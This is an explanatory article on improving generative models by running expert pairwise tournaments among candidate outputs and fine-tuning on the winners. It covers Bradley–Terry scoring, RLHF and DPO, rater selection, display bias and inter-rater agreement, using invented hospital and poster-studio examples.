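# Selecting generated outputs by expert tournament and fine-tuning on the winners

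## What the procedure is and what it rests on

Fine-tuning on tournament winners improves a generative model, a program that produces text, images or other material in response to a prompt. The model produces several outputs for each prompt, experts compare them two at a time, and the model then trains further on the best output for each prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known of the methods that use human judgments to train models in this way or others.

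Suppose a hospital wants a language model to turn discharge notes into letters that patients can follow. For each note, the model writes eight letters, called candidates. Experienced nurses compare the letters two at a time, and each comparison is a match decided by one nurse's vote or by several. In a knockout, which is one of several possible formats, four matches reduce the eight letters to four, two more reduce them to two, and a seventh decides the winner. The hospital repeats this for 500 notes, which takes 4,000 letters and 3,500 matches. The 500 notes, each paired with its winning letter, form the curated set. The hospital's engineers then fine-tune the model on this set, which means they continue its training for a short while so that it becomes more likely to write letters like the winners. Finally, they check on new notes whether readers prefer the fine-tuned model's letters to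 the original model's.

The hospital is invented. Published work covers the parts of this procedure, but no documented example seems to combine them, with human experts judging a bracket and a model being fine-tuned on the winners, so the case for the procedure has to rest on evidence about its parts.

### Why experts compare

The procedure suits work in which an expert can recognise a good output but cannot easily produce one on request or score it numerically. For example, an art director may see at a glance which of two posters is better without being able to draw either.

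*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) reports that labellers took about 4 minutes to write a summary of a passage and about 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries, on top of about 2.5 minutes of reading. They compared up to three pairs per passage so that one reading served several comparisons. A bracket of eight needs seven comparisons, which would take 10.5 minutes at that rate, more than twice the time needed to write one summary. With short texts, then, a tournament probably saves no expert time. It is worthwhile where a good example takes an expert hours to make, or where the best of eight candidates is better than what the expert would have written.

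Experts could also score each candidate alone, which needs only eight judgments. But one rater's 5 is another's 7, and a rater's own standard can shift over an afternoon. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the two methods in seven experiments, each with 100 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some workers gave a number for every item, while others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the higher value. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and calculated the share of wrong answers for each method.

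| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
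| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

(Taglines and search results have no true answer, so for those two the error is the rate at which workers disagreed with one another.)

Comparing did better than scoring on every line. This is a little surprising, because two scores show which item is higher, so scoring should give at least as much information as comparing. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by first scoring each. But the times overstate comparison's advantage, because a worker who sees items in pairs gives about half as many answers. If the scoring times are halved to allow for that, comparison is no longer faster for taglines, circles or search results. Taglines and search results are the tasks closest to judging a model's output, and the gaps in error there are only 2 and 5 points. The workers were also not experts. Overall,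 the experiments only mildly favour comparison for this purpose.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, divide the work differently, using both ratings and comparisons. Ratings can be cheaper, and a few of them roughly show an item's quality. Comparisons are better at separating close contenders but are wasted on pairs of the worst items. Their method, which they tested in simulation, can use ratings early and rely more on comparisons as the contenders emerge. Eight outputs from one model for one prompt will often be close enough in quality to make comparisons worth their cost.

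Comparing outputs shows which is better but not whether any of them is good enough, and adding more votes doesn't fix this. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, points out that a poor output will reliably beat a very poor one. So a bracket produces a winner even when all eight letters are unfit to send.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Votes are noisy. Two nurses may disagree about the same pair of letters, and one nurse may vote differently on Tuesday. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the standard way to reason about such votes. It gives each candidate a hidden quality score and ties the chance of a win to the difference between two scores. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, then

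P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If a = 1.2 and b = 0.4, the difference is 0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, and A wins with probability 1/1.45, or 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 69%, because only the difference enters the formula. So the scores, like the comparisons they come from, don't show whether an output is good enough.

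The scores can't be observed, so an analyst estimates them by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. With two candidates, if A wins 7 of 10 votes, the best estimate of a − b is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With more candidates, a computer adjusts all the scores together. It raises a candidate's score if the candidate has won more often than the current scores predict and lowers it if the candidate has won less often (Stanford course, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*). The estimates are comparable only if matches link all the candidates, directly or through others. Elo ratings, used in chess, apply the same correction after each match. Suppose B beats A in the example above, where A had a 69% chance of winning. With a step size of 0.1, A's score falls by 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.069, and B's rises by the same amount.

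Close matches are also the most informative, because the information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that A wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match and under 0.05 when one side wins 95% of the time.

The model's main assumption is that a single number sums up a candidate. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, each difference is 0.8, so A must be 1.6 above C and beat it 83% of the time. This pattern can fail when experts care about different things, such as accuracy and warmth. Even when it holds, a single vote is weak evidence of which candidate is better. A candidate that is 0.8 above each of its seven rivals would win three one-vote matches in a row only about a third of the time.

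### Four ways of training on judgments

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a set of prompts, each with an answer worth imitating. OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* describes these as examples of correct responses. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model gives those answers a higher probability. For text, it raises the probability of each next word or word fragment in the winning letter, given the note and the letter so far. Training doesn't use the losing letters or the margin of victory. A tournament changes where the examples come from but not the training itself.

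A reward model is a separate model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Developers train it on human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the model's scores for the two outputs as *a* and *b* and adjusting the model until winners tend to score above losers. The comparisons can come from rankings as well as matches. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of companies' documentation, reports that labellers for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, rated between 4 and 9 responses to a prompt from 1 to 7 and then ranked them. Every pair in a ranking became a training comparison, so nine responses without ties gave 36. A reward model can replace a human rater reasonably well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other on 70.8% of pairs of summaries, and the larger reward model agreed with a labeller on 69.7%.

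In RLHF, the generator writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This can repeat for many rounds without further human votes. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score to keep the generator close to its starting point. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without the penalty, the generator can drift towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

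Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator directly on pairs of winners and losers, without a separate reward model. Stanford's course presents it as Bradley–Terry fitting in which an output's score is β × log(p/q). Here p is the output's probability under the model in training, q is its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the starting version, and β is a constant that the developer sets. If β is 0.1 and training has so far doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, their scores are 0.069 and −0.069. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the winner only a 53% chance of beating the loser, so training continues to widen the gap between their scores. A knockout of eight outputs yields seven such pairs, whereas SFT would use only the overall winner.

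### Two precedents

Both of the usual precedents are past practices, and neither used a tournament. FeedME was a training method OpenAI used in the period of its GPT-3 models. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) summarises OpenAI's own index of models, which states that text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. For text-davinci-003, OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning with reward models. Like the tournament method, FeedME fine-tuned on selected outputs, but it selected them by an absolute score, so a prompt could yield several examples or none, whereas a bracket yields exactly one per prompt.

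Later work selects outputs with a model judge, an AI model that votes in place of a human. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote answers and judged whether each rewrite was an improvement. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the results, won 70% of comparisons against the same model fine-tuned on the original answers. GPT-4 decided those comparisons, so the figure reflects model preferences in both the training data and the evaluation.

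The other precedent is Emu, Meta's image generator, which Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained on 1.1 billion captioned pictures and then fine-tuned on 2,000. Automatic filters cut a pool of billions of pictures to 200,000, trained annotators cut those to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography kept the best 2,000, judging composition, lighting, colour and whether the picture told a story. Five annotators compared each pair of pictures from the tuned and untuned models, and found the tuned model's more appealing 82.9% of the time on one set of prompts and 91.2% on another.

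Very small sets already had a large effect. Against SDXL, a leading public model of the day, the untuned model won 24.8% of comparisons. After tuning on 100 pictures it won 60.3%, after 1,000 it won 63.2%, and after 2,000 it won 67.0%. Dai and colleagues offer a hypothesis for this: the model could already make beautiful pictures, and tuning restricted it to doing so. They add that tuning may not help with objects the model never properly learned. (A few top-ranked pictures also beat random ones in *Selecting Fine-Tuning Examples by Quizzing VLMs* (2025).)

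Emu is good evidence that fine-tuning on a small set of pictures chosen by experts can change a model a lot. It is weaker evidence for the tournament method, because its 2,000 pictures came from outside the model, whereas the tournament method trains a model only on outputs it could already produce. Emu's specialists also filtered the pictures instead of comparing them in pairs.

### What a tournament can be for

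Several related kinds of work use the word "tournament", and results from one do not automatically apply to another. Some tournaments rank whole models. *GenArena* (2026), for example, ranks image generators. A model judge compares their pictures two at a time, in both orders, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the results into a leaderboard. A generator's rank depends on its record over many prompts, so no single picture matters much.

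Other tournaments pick one output to give to a user. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, had a language model write eight solutions to a problem and ran a knockout of seven matches, in which AI verifiers voted on separate aspects such as logical soundness. Their method gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. *Maestro* (2025) uses a model judge to choose among pictures in much the same way. Both are forms of best-of-n selection, which generates n candidates and keeps one. Guan and Du do no training, so each new prompt needs eight new candidates and another tournament.

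The hospital uses the winners as training data, so biases that the raters share matter more than scattered errors. When a bracket picks the wrong answer for a user, that user gets a weaker answer. But one wrong winner among 500 training examples does little harm, and scattered errors partly cancel out. If all the raters share a preference, such as for longer letters, it affects the whole curated set and the model can learn it.

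Tournament results can also be used for training without SFT on the winners. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), which describes a Russian language model, ran brackets among answers from different models and used the results to train a reward model. It matched models of similar size so that the reward model would learn from close calls rather than obvious ones. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses tournament results as rewards in reinforcement learning for long written answers. Both methods use the losing outputs in training, whereas the hospital's 3,500 losing letters are not used after the brackets end.

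## Preparing the candidates, the question and the raters

Before any nurse votes, the hospital has to decide which letters enter the brackets, what to ask about them, who to ask and what to show on the screen. Any of these choices can favour one kind of letter in every match, and this bias doesn't cancel out over 500 prompts. It is worth checking for before the hospital pays for votes.

### Candidates

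A bracket can only exploit differences that exist. If the model writes almost the same letter eight times, the winner is barely better than the average. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The best of eight letters is then on average 1.42 standard deviations, or 0.71, above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.8, it is 1.14 above. (A real bracket gains less than this, because votes are noisy.)

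Developers can widen the spread by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. In *DesignPref* (2025), a dataset of designers' preferences between app screens, each model produced four variants of a screen at a high temperature for this reason. But a high temperature can also lower the average quality. In the example above, the wider spread is worthwhile only if the average falls by less than 0.43.

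Variation among candidates does harm when they differ in something that raters reward by mistake. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from video generation. The generator makes a clip by removing random noise step by step, and two clips that start from independent noise differ in amount of motion as well as in visual quality. Current generators make clean slow clips but often distort limbs or flicker when the action is fast. Annotators therefore tended to choose the clip with less motion, although their instructions mentioned only the match to the text, visual quality and consistency over time. After DPO training on about 10,000 such pairs, the model's score for visual quality rose from 0.192 to 0.371 on a benchmark of 128 prompts, but its score for motion fell from 0.680 to 0.535.

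Wu and colleagues then changed how they made the pairs. They mixed a real video with two different samples of noise, giving the noise a weight of 65% to 80%, and used the model to remove the noise from both mixtures. Because the first steps of noise removal determine the overall movement, both clips kept the movement of the real video and differed mainly in detail. Raters could then vote based on errors instead of motion. The trained model's motion score was 0.652, close to the original.

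However, the change made the clips in each pair so alike that the model learned less from them, and visual quality fell to 0.341. To make up for this, the researchers asked raters to vote on each second of video instead of the whole clip. In more than 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one segment. With 10,000 pairs labelled this way, instead of 30,000 with one vote each, the model scored 0.680 for motion and 0.376 for visual quality.

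These experiments used DPO, but a tournament would probably have the same problem, since the stiller clips would win their brackets and SFT would train the model to copy them. Most projects don't have a real example for every prompt to start from, but they can still hold constant whatever raters should ignore. For instance, if nurses tend to favour longer letters, the hospital can ask the model for letters of 250 to 300 words.

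#### One model or several

Mixing candidates from several models in a bracket may raise the quality of the best candidate, but some winners will then be outputs that the model being trained would rarely produce. The curated set will also take on the style of whichever model wins most often.

Style can separate two models very clearly. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied DPO data in which a larger model's answer always counted as the winner and a smaller model's as the loser. Suppose a share *p* of the larger model's answers has some feature, such as bullet points, and a share *q* of the smaller model's answers has it. Someone who looks only at that feature can then pick the winner with probability

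½ + ½ |*p* − *q*|

If *p* is 80% and *q* is 30%, the result is 75%, regardless of the quality of the answers. Training on such pairs lowered a small model's average over four benchmarks by 0.14 points, while training on data from many models, ranked by a model judge, raised it by 4.80. Using more models to generate answers, without a judge, recovered part of the difference.

That experiment is only a mild warning for tournaments, because no people voted in it and because SFT never trains on the losers, so it can't learn this particular shortcut. Adding models isn't always the remedy either. *More is Less* (2025) describes pitfalls of using multi-model data in safety training with DPO.

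Varying the settings of one model can cause similar trouble. When Wu and colleagues gave the two clips in a pair different amounts of noise, the clip that stayed closer to the real video usually won. The model quickly learned to fit those votes, but its videos got no better. For a first project, the safest source of candidates is the model the team wants to improve, run at a single setting.

#### What to filter out

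Some defects, such as a medicine missing from a discharge letter or a website failing to load, should disqualify a candidate whatever its other merits. Filtering out such candidates before the tournament avoids spending experts' expensive time on matches whose result is nearly certain. It also reduces the risk that the winner of a bracket is only the best of eight unusable outputs.

The filter should check only requirements with a yes-or-no answer. If it also removes posters that an automatic scorer rates as ugly, those ratings shape the curated set before a designer has seen any of the posters. When too few candidates pass, the model can generate more. If it keeps failing on a prompt, the team should drop the prompt and record why, since selection can't teach a model to do something it never does.

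### The question

A knockout needs one winner per match, so the simplest method is to ask which candidate is better overall. A bracket of eight has seven matches, so asking about six criteria separately, for example, would require 42 answers instead of seven. The team would also have to decide how much each criterion counts when one letter is more accurate and the other is warmer. With an overall question, the expert does this weighing, though perhaps not as the team would like.

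Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, looked at what goes into an overall choice. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated images, about 30 each, on a five-point scale from one image to the other. They gave an overall verdict and a verdict on each of six attributes:

- aesthetics
- style and colour
- composition, meaning the number and position of things
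- anatomy and the shape of objects
- stray artefacts
- whether the image contained the objects in the prompt

The overall verdict followed aesthetics closely and correlated strongly with every other attribute except the last. It seems an attractive picture could win without showing what the prompt asked for.

These are correlations, and only one person judged each pair, so they don't prove that looks decided the votes. A rater who liked an image may have scored it higher on everything else. Perhaps both images usually contained the right objects, so that attribute rarely had a chance to affect the vote. Even so, a team that needs its outputs to follow the prompt shouldn't rely on an overall vote to ensure that they do. It can check the prompt's requirements in the filter or ask raters about them separately.

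The wording of the attributes is a useful model for writing criteria. Artefacts included sparkles and unrendered patches but not deformed objects, which belonged under anatomy. Without that boundary, one rater might have counted a six-fingered hand under both attributes and another under only one. Raters could also answer "Not relevant", for instance about style when the prompt named none, so they didn't have to invent a preference.

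*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) used a much narrower instruction. Annotators had to judge only how well each image matched a text, and not prefer an image for being common, realistic or attractive unless the text required it. Most pairs of annotators reached moderate to substantial agreement. But raters answering a question this narrow would pick the most literal poster, even if another were better.

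Clear wording can't remove every disagreement between raters. According to *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), professional designers agree on things like readable typography, working layout and correct visual hierarchy but disagree on some other aspects of a design, and their disagreement isn't always noise. The benchmark collects ratings and written comments as well as forced rankings. Comments help a team that is drafting an instruction tell whether two experts disagree about the poster or about the question.

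A small pilot can show whether experts disagree because the instruction is unclear or because their tastes differ. Two experts vote independently on the same 20 pairs, then explain the votes on which they differ. If one thought the poster was for a phone screen and the other for a bus shelter, the instruction needs to specify where the poster will appear. If one prefers the colder palette, rewriting the instruction won't help.

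### The raters

An expert here is someone who notices the differences that matter to the people who will use the output. Who qualifies depends more on the task than on seniority. A nurse will notice a missing medicine in a discharge letter, but a patient may be a better judge of whether the letter is clear.

Expert raters are essential when other people would miss a mistake. *PrefPaint* (Bui, Phung and colleagues, 2026) used medical experts to judge generated pictures of polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Diagnostic software can be trained on such pictures, and it could learn false patterns if the anatomy is wrong. Expertise probably matters less for general picture quality. Parthasarathy and colleagues compared some of their AI researchers' ratings with those of college students and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 across the attributes. Cohen's kappa, a stricter measure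 that discounts chance agreement, ranged from 0.34 to 0.7.

A portfolio or professional qualification is a reasonable first screen for raters. *DesignPref* required at least one year of professional experience in interface design and paid $15.55 an hour for a task of about 90 minutes. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) paid experienced graphic designers about $90 an hour. The projects differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the higher rate. Paying by the hour is safer than paying by the vote, which rewards rushing.

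A second screen tests attention. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers picked the images most similar to a reference image. Some were "golden questions", where the reference itself was one of the options. For posters, a golden question could show two copies of one design, with a spelling mistake in the headline of one. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five such questions right. These questions need answers that don't depend on taste. If a team screens out designers for voting against the majority on ordinary pairs, agreement will rise, but partly because the team has narrowed the range of opinion.

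Training raters has the same danger. Practice matches can teach them how to use the screen and what the instruction means, but if a trainer corrects their taste, their later votes partly reflect the trainer's taste. Bui and colleagues gave their medical experts a detailed user guide but kept the judging simple, with only two buttons, "like" and "dislike". Those buttons rate one image at a time, so they don't suit a bracket, but a screen for matches can be as simple.

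### The display

Raters judge better when they can see what they are comparing with. In *How Good Is the Machine at the Imitation Game?* (Deliège, Marlot and colleagues, 2025), three specialists in art history and visual semiotics, the study of how images carry meaning, assessed imitations of five art movements and ten painters by the image generator Midjourney. They used nine scales, such as symmetrical to asymmetrical. In preliminary trials they rated images one at a time and found the results largely inconsistent. The researchers then combined the twenty images for each prompt into one large picture, and the experts rated each movement and its two painters on a single sheet. The experts found this method much more suitable because they could adjust one rating in the light of another.

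The evidence for the improvement is the experts' own impression, and they were describing a group of images rather than choosing the best one. For a tournament, the study suggests showing raters all eight candidates on one sheet before the first match, so that they know the range in advance. This precaution takes little effort, though nobody seems to have tested it for brackets.

The experts disagreed even after their ratings were grouped into categories. Deliège and colleagues converted the ratings into 135 comparisons between real and generated art and sorted each expert's results into four categories: excellent match, fair match, stereotype and bad match. The three experts' results fell in the same category for two comparisons and in three different categories for 58.

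#### Hidden sources and random order

Raters shouldn't know which model or setting produced a candidate, or how many matches it has already won, because any of these could sway their votes. But removing labels doesn't always hide the source. Deliège and colleagues gave up on blind rating because their experts could easily tell generated images from historical paintings. This problem matters less when all eight candidates come from one model.

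Position on the screen can also affect votes. Reviewers in *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* slightly favoured images displayed near the reference image, and the effect was statistically significant. Their mistakes on golden questions mostly involved very similar images, so position may matter most in the close matches late in a bracket.

Randomizing which letter appears on the left turns position bias into random error. Suppose that appearing on the left adds 0.4 to a letter's score. A letter that is really 0.8 better than its rival then wins 77% of the time on the left and 60% on the right, for an average of 68%, compared with 69% if there were no bias. If one model's letters always appeared on the left, that model would win 60% of matches between equally good letters. The software should randomize the sides separately for each vote. If it does so only once per match, the bias will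 favor the same letter for all three nurses voting on that match.

A team can measure its raters' bias toward one side by repeating some pairs with the sides swapped. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) had human raters judge every pair in both orders, using 15 pairs of answers for each of 25 instructions, for a total of 750 comparisons.

#### Ties

A tie button lets raters report that they see no difference, but it can mean discarding much of the data. Wu and colleagues allowed ties and kept only about 10,000 of their 30,000 pairs. A knockout can't discard tied matches, because one output from each match has to advance to the next round.

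A tie button may also change the votes of raters who don't press it. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested an "Equal" option with model judges. The option was meant to stop them choosing by position when they couldn't separate two summaries, but inconsistency between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. One judge, DeepSeek, chose the first summary 75.6% of the time without the option and 84.5% with it. People may behave differently, so this result doesn't rule out a tie button, but it is a reason to test one before relying on it.

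The four-point scale in *DesignPref* is a good compromise. Raters say which design they prefer and how strongly, so every match has a winner, and the team can still see which wins were narrow.

#### Time

Raters need enough time to examine both candidates in the form people will use. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied votes from Arena, a site where users describe a website, receive versions from two hidden models and vote for one. The researchers kept a vote only if the user had spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes with the websites. They also removed ties and required that both sites build successfully and differ by at least 5% of their characters. This left 6,858 pairs from July 2026, with a median of 188 seconds before the vote.

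The lower time limit removes people who voted almost immediately, and the upper one presumably removes those who stepped away. Time on the page is only a rough sign of attention, and the right limits depend on the material, since three minutes is reasonable for a website but long for a logo. A team can set its own limits after timing a few careful raters in the pilot. The checks on building and similarity don't depend on the voter, so the team can run them before anyone votes.

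Chi and colleagues also found some evidence that using a website reveals things that inspecting it does not. A model judge agreed with 65.6% of the human votes when it read only the websites' code, and with 69.1% when it also received a record of a software agent using the sites.

### A specification for a poster project

Suppose that a design studio wants to improve an image model's event posters. Its written specification might read as follows.

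| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Use 60 briefs from past clients. Each states the event, date, place, audience and printed size. |
| Candidates | Generate eight posters per brief with the model we intend to tune, all at one temperature. |
| Filter | Reject posters with missing or misspelt text, the wrong proportions or a near-copy in the same bracket. Replace them. Drop the brief if 40 attempts don't yield eight posters. |
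| Raters | Recruit four designers with at least three years of paid poster or print work. Check their portfolios. |
| Training | Give each designer a one-page guide and ten practice matches. Explain the screen, but don't comment on anyone's taste. |
| Pilot | Have all four vote on the same 20 pairs and discuss the differences. Rewrite the instruction if they read it differently. |
| Pay | Pay $90 an hour, including training and the pilot. |
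| Display | Show the brief first, then all eight posters on one sheet, then the matches. Hide file names and earlier results. Draw left and right at random for every vote. |
| Answers | Offer "much better" and "slightly better" for each side, with no tie and an optional comment. |
| Checks | Add five golden questions per designer and repeat 20 pairs with the sides swapped. |
| Time | Set no countdown. Review any vote that took under 10 seconds or over 10 minutes. |

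The brackets need 420 matches. At two minutes each, one vote per match takes 14 hours and costs $1,260, before training, the pilot and the checks. The designers see this instruction above every pair:

> The client will print one of these posters unchanged. Choose the one that would work better for the audience in the brief. People walking past should be able to tell what the event is and when and where it takes place. If one poster is clearly better at this, choose it, even if the other is more attractive. If both do it equally well, choose the one you would rather have in your portfolio. Don't reward a poster for looking familiar or for looking difficult to make.

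## Measuring and settling disagreement between raters

In the poster studio's pilot, four designers each judged the same 20 pairs, and they will have disagreed on many of them. The studio needs to know how much disagreement is normal, what caused it and whether more votes would help.

### Agreement statistics

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same candidate. If two designers agree on 14 of 20 pairs, their raw agreement is 70%. But two people tossing coins would agree on about half the pairs, so 70% is only about 20 percentage points better than chance.

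Cohen's kappa allows for this. If *P* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer, then

kappa = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

With *P* at 0.7 and *C* at 0.5, kappa is 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. The correction is larger when the answers are lopsided. Two raters who each choose the left poster 90% of the time would agree by chance on 82% of pairs, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. If the software randomizes the sides, answers this lopsided probably mean the raters favour one side of the screen.

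Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing votes. It also handles graded answers, so an analyst can treat "slightly better" against "much better" as a smaller disagreement than a vote for the other poster. When raters choose between two answers and use them about equally often, alpha is close to 2A − 1, where A is the proportion of raw agreement.

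Kendall's tau measures how closely two complete rankings agree. It is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four posters make six pairs, so if two designers order five pairs alike and one differently, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A knockout doesn't produce complete rankings, so to calculate tau, a team must have each pilot rater compare all six pairs in each of a few sets of four.

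Those complete sets also show cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A cycle in one person's votes suggests that the person guessed or changed standards partway through. Someone who guesses on all three pairs produces a cycle a quarter of the time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes checking for cycles as a test of a rater's consistency that is less open to bias than asking the same question twice.

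Majority votes can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three designers rank posters A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the winner of a bracket depends on the draw.

In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) notes that researchers don't all accept the usual cut-offs for "moderate" or "substantial" agreement, and recommends reporting confidence intervals. If two designers agree on 14 of 20 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 90%, or a kappa of about 0 to 0.8. A pilot of 20 pairs can therefore expose an unclear instruction but can't measure agreement precisely. If two raters' true agreement rate is 62%, it takes about 60 pairs to distinguish them from guessers.

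High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, either. Four designers who all miss a wrong date on a poster agree perfectly.

### How much designers agree

Designers often disagree about which of two designs is better. In *DesignPref*, 20 designers each judged the same 600 pairs of app screens (12,000 comparisons). On average, any two of them chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, and both kappa and alpha were 0.248. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and lowest for screens such as logins, cameras and media players, at 54% to 57%.

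The participants also used the four-point scale very differently. One answered "much better" in 0.17% of votes and another in 93.67%. These strong votes matched the majority 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for weak votes, so the strength of a vote carries some information. But a team that wants to give strong votes more weight should first adjust for how often each rater gives them.

Inexperience may explain some of the disagreement. *DesignPref* calls its raters professionals, but *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) reports the same results for a group that ranged from students who had taken one introductory course to people with design-related jobs. It also reports a working time of 2.5 to 4 hours instead of 90 minutes.

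However, the more experienced designers in *TASTE* agreed even less. Zhu and colleagues recruited ten professionals with 4 to 10 years of experience. One panel of five judged aesthetics, and the other judged how well images followed a written description. For each of nine criteria, the designers saw 80 prompts with one image from each of four models, and compared all six pairs of images. The researchers then converted each designer's votes into a ranking.

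| Panel and criterion | Mean tau | Pairs that two designers order alike | Prompts with a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics: overall preference | 0.159 | 58% | 15% |
| Aesthetics: mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% | 13% |
| Aesthetics: visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% | 9% |
| Aesthetics: typography | 0.119 | 56% | 8% |
| Aesthetics: colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% | 14% |
| Description: typography | 0.224 | 61% | 6% |
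| Description: spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 59% | 15% |
| Description: overall preference | 0.163 | 58% | 15% |
| Description: colour accuracy | 0.144 | 57% | 11% |
| Random rankings | 0 | 50% | 21% |

Zhu and colleagues compared the designers' votes with what random raters would produce, using tau, the size of the majority on each pair, and how often the majority's votes formed a cycle. On every criterion, the designers agreed far more than random raters would. The cycle rate was at or below the random rate for every criterion, though the difference was statistically significant for only four.

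Agreement was highest for typography in the description panel, where designers judged whether the image contained the requested words, correctly spelled, and lowest for colour harmony. This makes sense because spelling has a right answer, but each criterion had its own prompts, which may explain some of the difference. For comparison, the researchers ran the same calculation on people's rankings of sushi and films, which gave mean taus of 0.144 and 0.216. Crowd workers judging photo-style images reached 0.302.

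Even so, agreement was weak. All five designers chose the same image in only 17% of comparisons, and 47% split three to two. The designers also disagreed when marking elements that didn't belong in an image, with alphas of only 0.141 and 0.165. The share of images marked as having a major error ranged from 3% to 26% across designers, but most of the disagreement was over whether an image had a minor error or none. A filter that rejects posters with "errors" therefore needs a list of which errors count.

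#### Pay and pace

Each designer in the description panel made 1,920 comparisons in about 13 hours, or one every 24 seconds, including the time spent reading prompts and learning the task. At about $90 an hour, a comparison cost roughly 60 cents. The aesthetics panel worked at the same pace, and the two panels together cost about $13,000.

#### Model judges

A model judge would be much cheaper, but Zhu and colleagues found that six models that read images and text and three programs that score images hardly did better than guessing. Averaged over the nine criteria, these judges agreed with the panel's majority 49.9% to 54.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers swapped the order of the images, the six models chose the same position both times in 44% to 87% of pairs. These were open models with at most 33 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

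Agreement between individual designers and the panel was also low. Zhu and colleagues report that a single designer matched the majority 74.1% of the time, but this counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. Their vote totals imply that a designer matched the majority of the other four only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. A small model they trained on the panel's votes reached 61.1%, so it predicted the panel's choices about as well as another designer would.

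A model judge may also reflect the wrong group's judgments. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair of answers. Three open models agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts'.

### What a majority vote adds

Agreement between raters gives an estimate of how reliable one vote is. Suppose that there is a shared view of which candidate is better in each match, and that every rater independently sides with it with probability *p*. Two raters agree when both side with the shared view or both go against it, so

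agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

An agreement of 0.624, as in *DesignPref*, gives a *p* of about 0.75. A majority of three is right if all three raters side with the shared view or exactly two do:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

So three votes raise the chance of a right result from 75% to 84%. Five raise it to 90% and seven to 93%.

A team can save some of these votes by stopping when the result is settled. If the first two raters agree, the third can't change the outcome, so a best-of-three match needs only 2.4 votes on average.

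The reliability of a majority vote also depends on its margin. If a single vote is right 75% of the time, a 3–0 result is right 96% of the time, but a 2–1 result is still right only 75% of the time because two opposing votes cancel out.

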